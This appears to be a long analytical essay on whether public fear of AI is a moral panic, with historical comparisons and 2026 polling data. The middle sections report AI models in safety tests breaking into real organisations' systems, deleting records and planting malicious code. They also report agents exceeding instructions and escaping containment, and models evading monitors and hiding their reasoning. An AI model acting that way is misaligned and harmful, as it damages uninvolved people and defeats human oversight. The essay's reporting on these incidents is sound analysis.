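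In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, a risk they could not rule out by calculation, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of recombinant DNA experiments.

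The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the experiments, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. Some experiments required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence showed that the danger was small. In one test, researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. No epidemic followed, and by 1982 diabetics could use insulin made by altered bacteria.

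Most people forgot about grey goo, the swarm of self-copying machines from Eric Drexler's 1986 book, because nobody built such a machine or came close. The chemist Richard Smalley also argued that no machine could place atoms one at a time as freely as Drexler imagined. In 2004 Drexler wrote, with Chris Phoenix, that tiny factories would not need to copy themselves.

Nobody can currently settle the fear of AI by calculation. Companies train a model on huge amounts of text and reward it for good results, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and no theory predicts what the trained model will do in an unfamiliar situation. There is also no natural equivalent to learn from, as there was for colliders. The fear is unlikely to fade as the fear of grey goo did, because AI agents already exist and companies sell them.

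The remaining option is to manage the risks, as scientists did with recombinant DNA. The precedent is encouraging, but Berg and his colleagues had advantages that AI companies lack. They stopped before any accident, most of them worked in universities, and they could use weakened bacteria without spoiling the research. An AI company that weakens its model has a worse product than its rivals.

### A cultural appetite for apocalypse

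Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) places the fear of AI in a longer series of fears about technology. It argues that Western societies have been very receptive to predictions of technological doom since the First World War, whatever the technology of the day. Before 1914, even rapid industrial change produced almost no popular fear of this kind. Afterwards, writers and politicians across Europe expected the next war to end civilisation, and in 1932 Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would destroy it.

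Civilisation survived the bombing of the Second World War. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. Later fears of apocalypse included bombs designed to poison the whole planet with fallout, mass starvation from overpopulation, the exhaustion of metals, and nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

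Landau-Taylor finds the same course of events each time. Intellectuals argue, usually correctly, that some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some then describe, with careful qualifications, how this could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

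He thinks the mistake is jumping from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and he sees it in writing about AI too. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* needed an added note to explain that 2027 was only its writers' single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. He does not conclude that AI is safe, and he asks readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

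This pattern, like Thierer's six explanations for technopanics, explains why a prediction becomes popular, and it would fit a true prediction just as well. The earlier predictions also failed for different reasons. The world avoided mass famine in the 1970s largely because farmers grew much more food. City air and rivers became cleaner partly because most wealthy countries made industry clean them up, as Landau-Taylor grants.

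The fear of nuclear war is even harder to count as a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to guess that it was malfunctioning. He was right, but it may be partly luck that there has been no nuclear war in eighty years. Nuclear winter also has more scientific support than Landau-Taylor allows. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

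His point about timing is better. The argument that a very capable machine might escape human control is old, and by itself it gives no reason to expect this within five years rather than five hundred. Only evidence about actual systems can help estimate the timing, and until recently there was very little.

### Break-ins during safety tests

On 30 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its own Claude models. It added a fourth in a fuller assessment published in September. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside firm, in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions stated that there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a configuration mistake, and the models used it to get into real organisations' systems.

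One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which put harmful code into a public software library that programmers worldwide download from. Fifteen outside systems installed the code.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it carried on, and stopped only when given unmistakable proof. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.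 Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful step about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

The incidents show that a model can harm strangers while pursuing an assigned task, despite plenty of evidence that it should stop. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own beyond the exercise, cooperated with each other or tried to hide anything. One model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but it usually kept attacking when researchers replayed the situation. All the models had been told to hack, and their usual safeguards were switched off. A search of about 481 million records of other runs found nothing else as serious. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but the company has agreed to let METR, an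 independent evaluator, examine the records and question its staff.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. A model it was developing had hacked an outside system after another testing firm made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have done much the same thing, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. But human carelessness about internet connections also explains all of the cases, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. Repeated cases make it more certain that models behave this way, but they add little to the evidence for a catastrophe, because each one was contained and fairly small.

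### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked.

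OpenAI's second pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Monitoring systems had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the company's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The public first heard about the pause alongside reports that OpenAI agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions that summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, the agents reposted already public information elsewhere. The agencies involved said no private information had leaked.

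The autumn pause shows that monitoring worked at least once and that a leading company can survive stopping for eleven days. The people best placed to observe these models thought the problem serious enough to interrupt expensive work. This does not show that the model would have done any damage, and a company facing angry legislators also has reasons to appear cautious. OpenAI says it expects to pause again, and it does not claim that its isolated test environments are impossible to escape.

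### More attacks, by familiar means

The evidence on misuse comes from a government agency, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 3 November its head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, AI was helping people find software flaws much faster, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used those flaws. Three weeks later, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

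The attackers were combining cheap AI models with automated tools that security professionals had designed to test defences. The NCSC stressed that they were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts faster and more numerous attacks by people with the same aims as before.

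AI misuse is already happening on a scale that a national agency can notice. The harm is real, since organisations once too obscure to be worth an expensive attack may now be targets, but it is not evidence of a catastrophe. The NCSC's November report describes something much closer to a wave of burglaries than to a "digital Pearl Harbor", Thierer's example of threat inflation. That may be changing, though. In December the agency published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

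### Monitoring gets harder

Companies usually monitor AI agents with other AI systems, which read an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to block harmful actions in time. On 2 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this is becoming more difficult. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make an agent easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

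Newer models can solve harder problems than older ones without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to. In simulated tests where researchers told models to escape, the newer ones also more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions.

These findings are about what models can do on request, and a weakness in monitoring does not mean that models are already doing harm. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), notes that AISI gave no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

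But the other evidence from 2026 makes the finding more worrying. A monitor caught the model that prompted OpenAI's autumn pause. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor it was testing would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved", meaning that developers can't yet guarantee that a system will behave as they intend. They therefore depend heavily on detecting when it doesn't.

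These observations partly answer Landau-Taylor. The first steps of the loss-of-control story are no longer speculative, because agents have exceeded their instructions, containment has failed and oversight is getting weaker. Anthropic's evidence includes no examples of the later steps, in which a system holds on to goals of its own and defeats the people trying to stop it. Whether, or how quickly, the first steps might lead to the later ones is still a matter of judgement.

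### An inverted panic

Companies that sold leaded petrol insisted for decades that it was safe, whereas the heads of AI companies warn that their own products could be dangerous. Many people find this suspicious. Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental costs of AI, and Travis LaCroix, a researcher at Durham University, develop that suspicion into a theory in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026). They accept that the alarm resembles Cohen's moral panics on the surface, with lurid coverage, expert diagnoses and demands for exceptional measures. But they think it inverts his model in two ways. The people raising the alarm are the industry's own chief executives, scientists and investors rather than outside moralists, and the folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of a commercial product rather than a marginal group like the Mods and Rockers.

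According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the industry gains from this in several ways. Saying that software could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, which attracts investors. Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as data centres' use of electricity and water, the copying of artists' work, and surveillance. Strict licensing could burden small competitors more than large companies. And if people think of AI as a creature with a will of its own, a company can blame its security failures on the AI. They believe OpenAI did this after the attack on Hugging Face. Protesters who attack "AI" as a single enemy unintentionally help the industry, because they strengthen the impression that such a creature exists.

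Others have made parts of this argument. In their 2024 essay *American Paranoia*, Choi and Babcock write that news stories cast AI as an "amoral superman" and so hide the people who make and profit from it. Their evidence is thin, since they asked ChatGPT what the writers of some Fox News and *New York Times* articles were afraid of. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, about the July disclosure, is subtitled "Real worry or marketing?" One of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting that its three victims made it better than OpenAI.

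Luccioni and LaCroix's first premise is, rightly, that "AI" refers to many different things, and that a claim about one may not hold for another. The same is true of "the panic about AI", which in their paper covers both protests against data centres and warnings of human extinction. The theory is weaker for grouping these together, because they have different causes and may not be equally justified.

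They also show that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but they never measure the exaggeration, so they have not shown that the fear is disproportionate, which is what separates a panic from a justified alarm. They also understate the Hugging Face incident. They write that the agents went online to "examine datasets", whereas Condon's report for the Associated Press calls the same event a cyberattack.

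### Warnings that cost the speaker

If alarm about AI were mainly marketing, it should be rare among people who lose by raising it. It should also not lead anyone to do anything expensive, and it should have begun only when there was a product to advertise.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models and exempted small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after securing amendments. The governor vetoed the bill. The companies' responses count against the idea that the industry as a whole was using fear to obtain strict rules, but they support the suspicion that some executives warn of danger in general while opposing particular laws.

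Risk warnings to investors are hardly evidence either way. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a headline about Anthropic warning of "existential risks to humanity" in a filing. American companies that sell securities must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over omissions. Lawyers would therefore have had reason to include the warning whatever anyone at the company believed.

Employees are better witnesses because they often own shares in their company and stand to lose money if a model is not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many staff at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

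A sceptic can reply that calling a model "too powerful to release" flatters its developer, and that anonymous sources cannot be questioned. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it was worried about misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 could do very little by today's standards. Unlike the fears about GPT-2, the 2026 fears are supported by a series of documented break-ins.

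Some people have made more visible sacrifices over their concerns about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, the company let him keep them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared computer science's highest award with Hinton, told the BBC that year that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Prominent warnings can also bring fame and invitations, but it is hard to see how these three were advertising a chatbot.

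The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't have a model to sell either. In August it reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only at the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Because AISI exists to study AI risk, it may benefit when the public takes that risk seriously, but it was embarrassing for the institute to admit that it had lost control of a test.

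People who dismiss the danger of AI have interests too. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in many AI companies, called the fear of AI a moral panic in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between Baptists, who supported Prohibition in the United States out of conviction, and bootleggers, who gained from it. Andreessen argued that sincere campaigners against AI risk might likewise be serving companies that want protection from competitors. The distinction is useful, but it does not show that the campaigners are wrong about the risk.

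### Warnings from before there was a product

The fear is also much older than the AI industry, and the writers and scientists who raised it early on had no AI product to promote. The 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with the machines destroying humanity. When a computer still filled a room, Alan Turing expected machines to take control eventually. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. Five years later I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes, described a machine that could design better machines. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

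Marketing cannot explain where the fear of superhuman AI came from, though it may explain why companies repeat it so often and which parts they stress. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI well before today's leading AI companies existed. According to Landau-Taylor, whose Palladium essay is hostile to Yudkowsky's predictions that superhuman AI was near, those predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create the companies. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

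An early warning can still be wrong. Wiener and Good were reasoning about machines that nobody could test, as Drexler was with grey goo, and Yudkowsky's nonprofit depended on donations from people who shared his fears. But the dates show that someone can hold this belief without a commercial reason, so the fact that Amodei or Altman might profit from it justifies at most a small reduction in anyone's estimate of the danger. Their predictions deserve the skepticism people usually apply to a salesman, but their admissions, such as a test that went wrong or an explanation they had to withdraw, deserve less, particularly when outsiders can check the records.

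Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger argument when they object to treating AI as too extraordinary for ordinary law, and a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in mid-November could test it. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times and carried out unauthorised attacks. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (AP, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. Public nuisance is a legal concept several centuries older than the computer, and a court can decide whether OpenAI created one without deciding whether AI threatens humanity. In such a case, a company that had hoped to profit from sounding dangerous would have its own disclosures used against it.

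## Public opinion on AI: passing panic or settled preference

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. A classic panic would be sudden, hostile and short. Concern about AI jumped in 2023, but it has stayed at about the same level for the three years since, even as more people have used the technology. Polls about human extinction are much less reliable because the answers depend heavily on the wording. Few voters have treated AI as a leading issue. The lasting part of public opinion is a fairly moderate wish for slower development and stricter rules. Politicians who want to dismiss that wish as a panic have to address the values behind it as well as the facts.

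### Five years of one question

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has the longest record. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest wave, in June 2026, it surveyed 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The age figures come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

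| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 59% |

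Almost all of the rise came in the eight months after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. Pew had worded the 2021 question slightly differently, but it used the same wording immediately before and after the jump, so the change in wording does not explain it. The rise was sudden enough for a panic, but the plateau afterwards fits less well. Three years is not very long, though, given that the British Home Secretary who blamed the cinema for juvenile crime took sixteen years to change his mind.

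Results from other repeated surveys have varied more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a joint project with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. A Quinnipiac University poll in March found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

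Quinnipiac asked again in September, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei had asked for a slowdown and the president had called the danger a hoax. A panic should have raised the number, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put at 53%.

The age pattern is also unusual for a technopanic. Adam Thierer's first explanation for such panics is that older people distrust what young people take up, and in 2023 older adults were indeed more concerned about AI than younger ones. Since then, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, and fallen slightly among those over 65. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

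In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Luccioni and LaCroix describe students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, activists throwing acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals attacking an AI research institute in Montréal. Unlike the Mods and Rockers, who were teenagers with no influence, the targets of this hostility are some of the richest companies in the world. Distrust of a powerful industry is common in politics, and people can have good reasons for it.

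### How many people expect extinction

The most quoted figure comes from an online poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026. Hammer writes that 63% of Americans think AI has the potential to "destroy humanity". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks this down into 17% who called it "almost certain", 20% who saw a "significant" risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

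About two-fifths of the 63% chose the mildest of the three answers. A "moderate" risk of extinction might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. The timing also matters, because interviews began the day after Amodei's essay came out and were still going on when Trump replied to it.

Other questions give very different totals. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but people can be somewhat concerned about something quite unlikely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June said extinction was *likely*. Far fewer people mention danger when pollsters let them describe AI in their own words. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, the share who said they were afraid of AI or thought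 it dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10%.

Jain's survey also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and 6% named AI. Almost everyone who thought extinction likely left it off the list. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives. Some may also have picked "likely" to show that they dislike where AI is going. Either way, the 27% who chose "likely" probably don't act on that answer, and far more voters would have named AI if the public were in a panic.

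AI looks far more important to voters when pollsters ask about it directly. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters want anyone running for president in 2028 to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs, and rate this as essential or important. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and the question includes jobs, which voters care about anyway.

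### What people want done

In a late September survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half thought it that important for the government to compete with China.

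The September alarm seems to have added little here, too. An Economist/YouGov poll in May had already found that 71% of respondents thought AI was moving "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Support is strongest for safety rules. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. Support for stopping development is weaker. When offered four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The *Politico* poll found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% in favour of continuing, but its wording described today's AI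 as already "good enough", which makes it sound as if little would be lost by pausing.

Wording can reverse the overall result of a poll on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in a March NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, a worse balance than for anything else in the poll except the Democratic Party and Iran. In July, the polling firm HarrisX found that 56% of 2,011 registered voters had a favourable view and 36% an unfavourable one, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026). The results probably differ partly because 28% of NBC's voters gave neither answer, compared with 8% of HarrisX's. Many people have mixed feelings, and if they are pressed to choose a side, the result can be either favourable or unfavourable.

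Opinion moved quickly in 2026 only on data centres. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts opposition to new data centres nearby at 61% in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. Over the same months, people's expectations of how AI would affect the country did not change significantly, and 68% still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, those who opposed a local data centre mostly cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). These are ordinary planning objections that would also apply to other industrial sites, such as an aluminium smelter.

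Even on data centers, most people are not asking for a ban. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* tested two replies to an argument for building more of them. The reply that companies should build them while protecting consumers and paying their fair share had a net rating of +44, compared with +4 for the reply that the country should slow or stop construction.

Data centres were a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections of November 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report. Hammer thought they could cause a Republican to lose his Senate seat in Ohio and hurt a Democratic House candidate in New York, and expected the president's support for AI not to help Republicans. Jain's survey suggests a smaller effect on votes, because few people named AI as a top issue that spring. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC they trusted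 neither.

### Whether somebody manufactured the concern

Some conservatives think the alarm about AI in September 2026 was a campaign. Early that month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Thorne (2026) argues in *The Birth of a Panic* that such waves of fear are no accident, and questions how a warning from an unknown researcher could reach the media and Congress so quickly. Hammer calls the concern an "information operation" and blames the companies' executives for encouraging it. Luccioni and LaCroix, who do not share Hammer's politics, also think the industry cultivates the fear.

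When pollsters asked the same question twice, answers changed much less than the "sea change in less than a year" that Hammer describes. Hammer compares a December 2025 poll that found Americans evenly divided about data centres with answers to a different question, about extinction. Speed is not good evidence of a plot either, since a resignation like Coxon's, weeks after AI models had broken into real companies, would have made the news without anyone promoting it.

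There is better evidence that people take some of their opinions from politicians. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Both groups lived through the same events, so the events alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have been reacting against Trump, and conservatives following him. The jump in Pew's series could also reflect outside influence. Millions of people first tried a chatbot in 2023, but that was also the year of the open letter calling for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google.

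The public cannot have taken its list of worries from the executives, though. The executives talk mostly about systems that escape control, but when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm others and 33% said AI agents acting by themselves. The year's sharpest shift in opinion was against data centres, which the same executives want to build. Americans are also wary of the executives themselves. About half told *Politico*'s pollsters that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

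Fears about jobs are harder to interpret. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, but only 30% worried that it would make their own job obsolete, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Both groups could be right, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer opportunities overall but most people who felt safe would keep their jobs. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that people learned this fear from the news, as a sceptic could argue.

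### What users and experts think

People who use AI more tend to be less alarmed by it, which partly supports the idea that alarm comes from ignorance. In Annenberg's summer survey of 1,320 citizens, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, party, education and income. Having heard a lot about AI made no difference once they accounted for use.

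This has the same weakness as Mary Preston's survey of radio listeners, because people who dislike AI may avoid it. Over time, concern did not fall as use and familiarity grew. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, although the question had changed a little. Gallup found that the share calling themselves knowledgeable about AI grew from 64% to 70% over about the same period. Heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose local data centres (60% and 64%). A teacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to write assignments and is frustrated by the president's opposition to regulating it.

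AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2025 Pew published a comparison of about 5,400 adults with about 1,000 AI experts, whom it found among speakers and authors at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Eileen Yam, who directs this research at Pew, discussed the "night and day" gap in an interview with Robert Wiblin. In Yam's surveys, much of the public's unease comes from fears that AI will erode human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

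The experts know more about the technology, but people who expected AI to do harm would be less likely to build careers on it. Pew also surveyed the experts in 2024, before the break-ins. The experts and the public differed little on policy. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half worried that the government would regulate it too little.

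The heads of the big AI companies have promised an "age of abundance", cures for all diseases and much faster economic growth, as Luccioni and LaCroix recount. Most of the public is unconvinced. In Annenberg's summer survey, 18% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be positive and 39% expected a negative one. If people believed whatever the industry said, they would share more of its hopes as well as its fears.

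### From "panic" to "disregard"

Hammer considers the panic baseless, so he advises politicians to lead and not to "pander to the mob". He cites Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who held that a representative betrays his constituents if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. Hammer grants that majority sentiment matters, but points out that majorities have been badly wrong and once supported eugenics and forced sterilisation.

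Calling public opposition to AI a panic is a reason to ignore it only if that opposition rests entirely on predictions of harm. If a government plans a motorway through a valley and engineers show that it will be safe, quiet and clean, the residents may still not want it. They may object that the city gets the benefit while they lose the fields, or that nobody asked them, and the engineers' findings don't resolve either complaint.

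Much of what people say about AI expresses a judgement about what matters, not just a prediction. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 5% said the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 37% said they did not, and most of the rest said they didn't know enough to answer. A person can believe that AI is safe and still object to a handful of companies deciding how everybody will work. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. That is partly a forecast, but calling it "too difficult" is also a value judgement. Similarly, the Nottinghamshire knitters' bill to regulate their trade was about who should gain from the frames and on what terms. The later growth of total employment does not show that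 they were wrong to want it.

People's values usually depend partly on factual beliefs, which can be false. Someone who wants a pause in AI development only because they believe extinction is "almost certain" has no reason to want one if it isn't. An objection to a data centre over electricity bills depends on whether the data centre raises them. Values also change, as they have on whether daughters should choose their own husbands.

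Slowing AI down can also harm people who never agreed to it. Medical research is the only one of Annenberg's thirteen areas in which Americans expect AI to do more good than harm, and a delay would hurt patients who might have benefited from earlier treatment. Many of them live in other countries and can't vote in American elections. Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors was democratic and popular, but smoke from the coal burned in their place still killed people. If consent is a reason to slow down, the people harmed by slowing down also have a claim to be asked.

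So politicians need to find out how many people would still want this if they were better informed and clearly told the drawbacks. The polls partly answer that question. The 86% who support safety standards had heard that these might slow development. Fox News reported that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep ahead of countries such as China. It is easier to accept slower development in a survey than in practice, but these majorities are large. Support for halting construction or development altogether is much weaker and more sensitive to wording, so a politician would have a stronger case for resisting it.

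Burke made his argument to the voters of Bristol in 1774, just after they had elected him. He later argued in detail for freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, which many of those voters opposed. In 1780 he withdrew from the Bristol election because he was going to lose.

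## What a list of past panics can prove

A list of past panics proves that people sometimes raise the alarm over something harmless, but not that they usually do, because the writers who compile these lists look for alarms that turned out to be false. For a politician deciding whether to dismiss the public's fear of AI as one more panic, the history justifies at most modest extra skepticism toward warnings that come with no evidence of their own.

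### The argument from coffee

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared the fear that AI will destroy humanity to old fears about coffee. The writer Daniel Jeffries made the comparison at length in an online thread that drew more than 800,000 views. *AI #45*, an issue of an AI newsletter, reprints much of the thread. Jeffries described how monarchs shut coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and how some Muslim rulers treated coffee as an intoxicant like alcohol. Hardly anyone now remembers the dispute, and Jeffries expected that within a decade children would find the fuss about AI just as strange.

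Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger from AI seriously, replied to the coffee argument in 2024. He could not see how the fact that one feared thing proved harmless could be evidence about another, and he considered several interpretations that might make sense of the argument.

Perhaps the alarm over coffee shows that people can be alarmed and wrong, but that refutes only someone who is completely certain of catastrophe, and few people are. Nor does it give others much reason to be less confident, just as hearing about a lottery winner is no reason to be less confident that you will lose.

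Or perhaps the coffee example is meant to remind readers of other cases, such as marijuana and violent video games, and so of how often people worry about nothing. But readers could just as well remember tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which people worried about too little. Somebody would have to show that people overreact more often than they underreact, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

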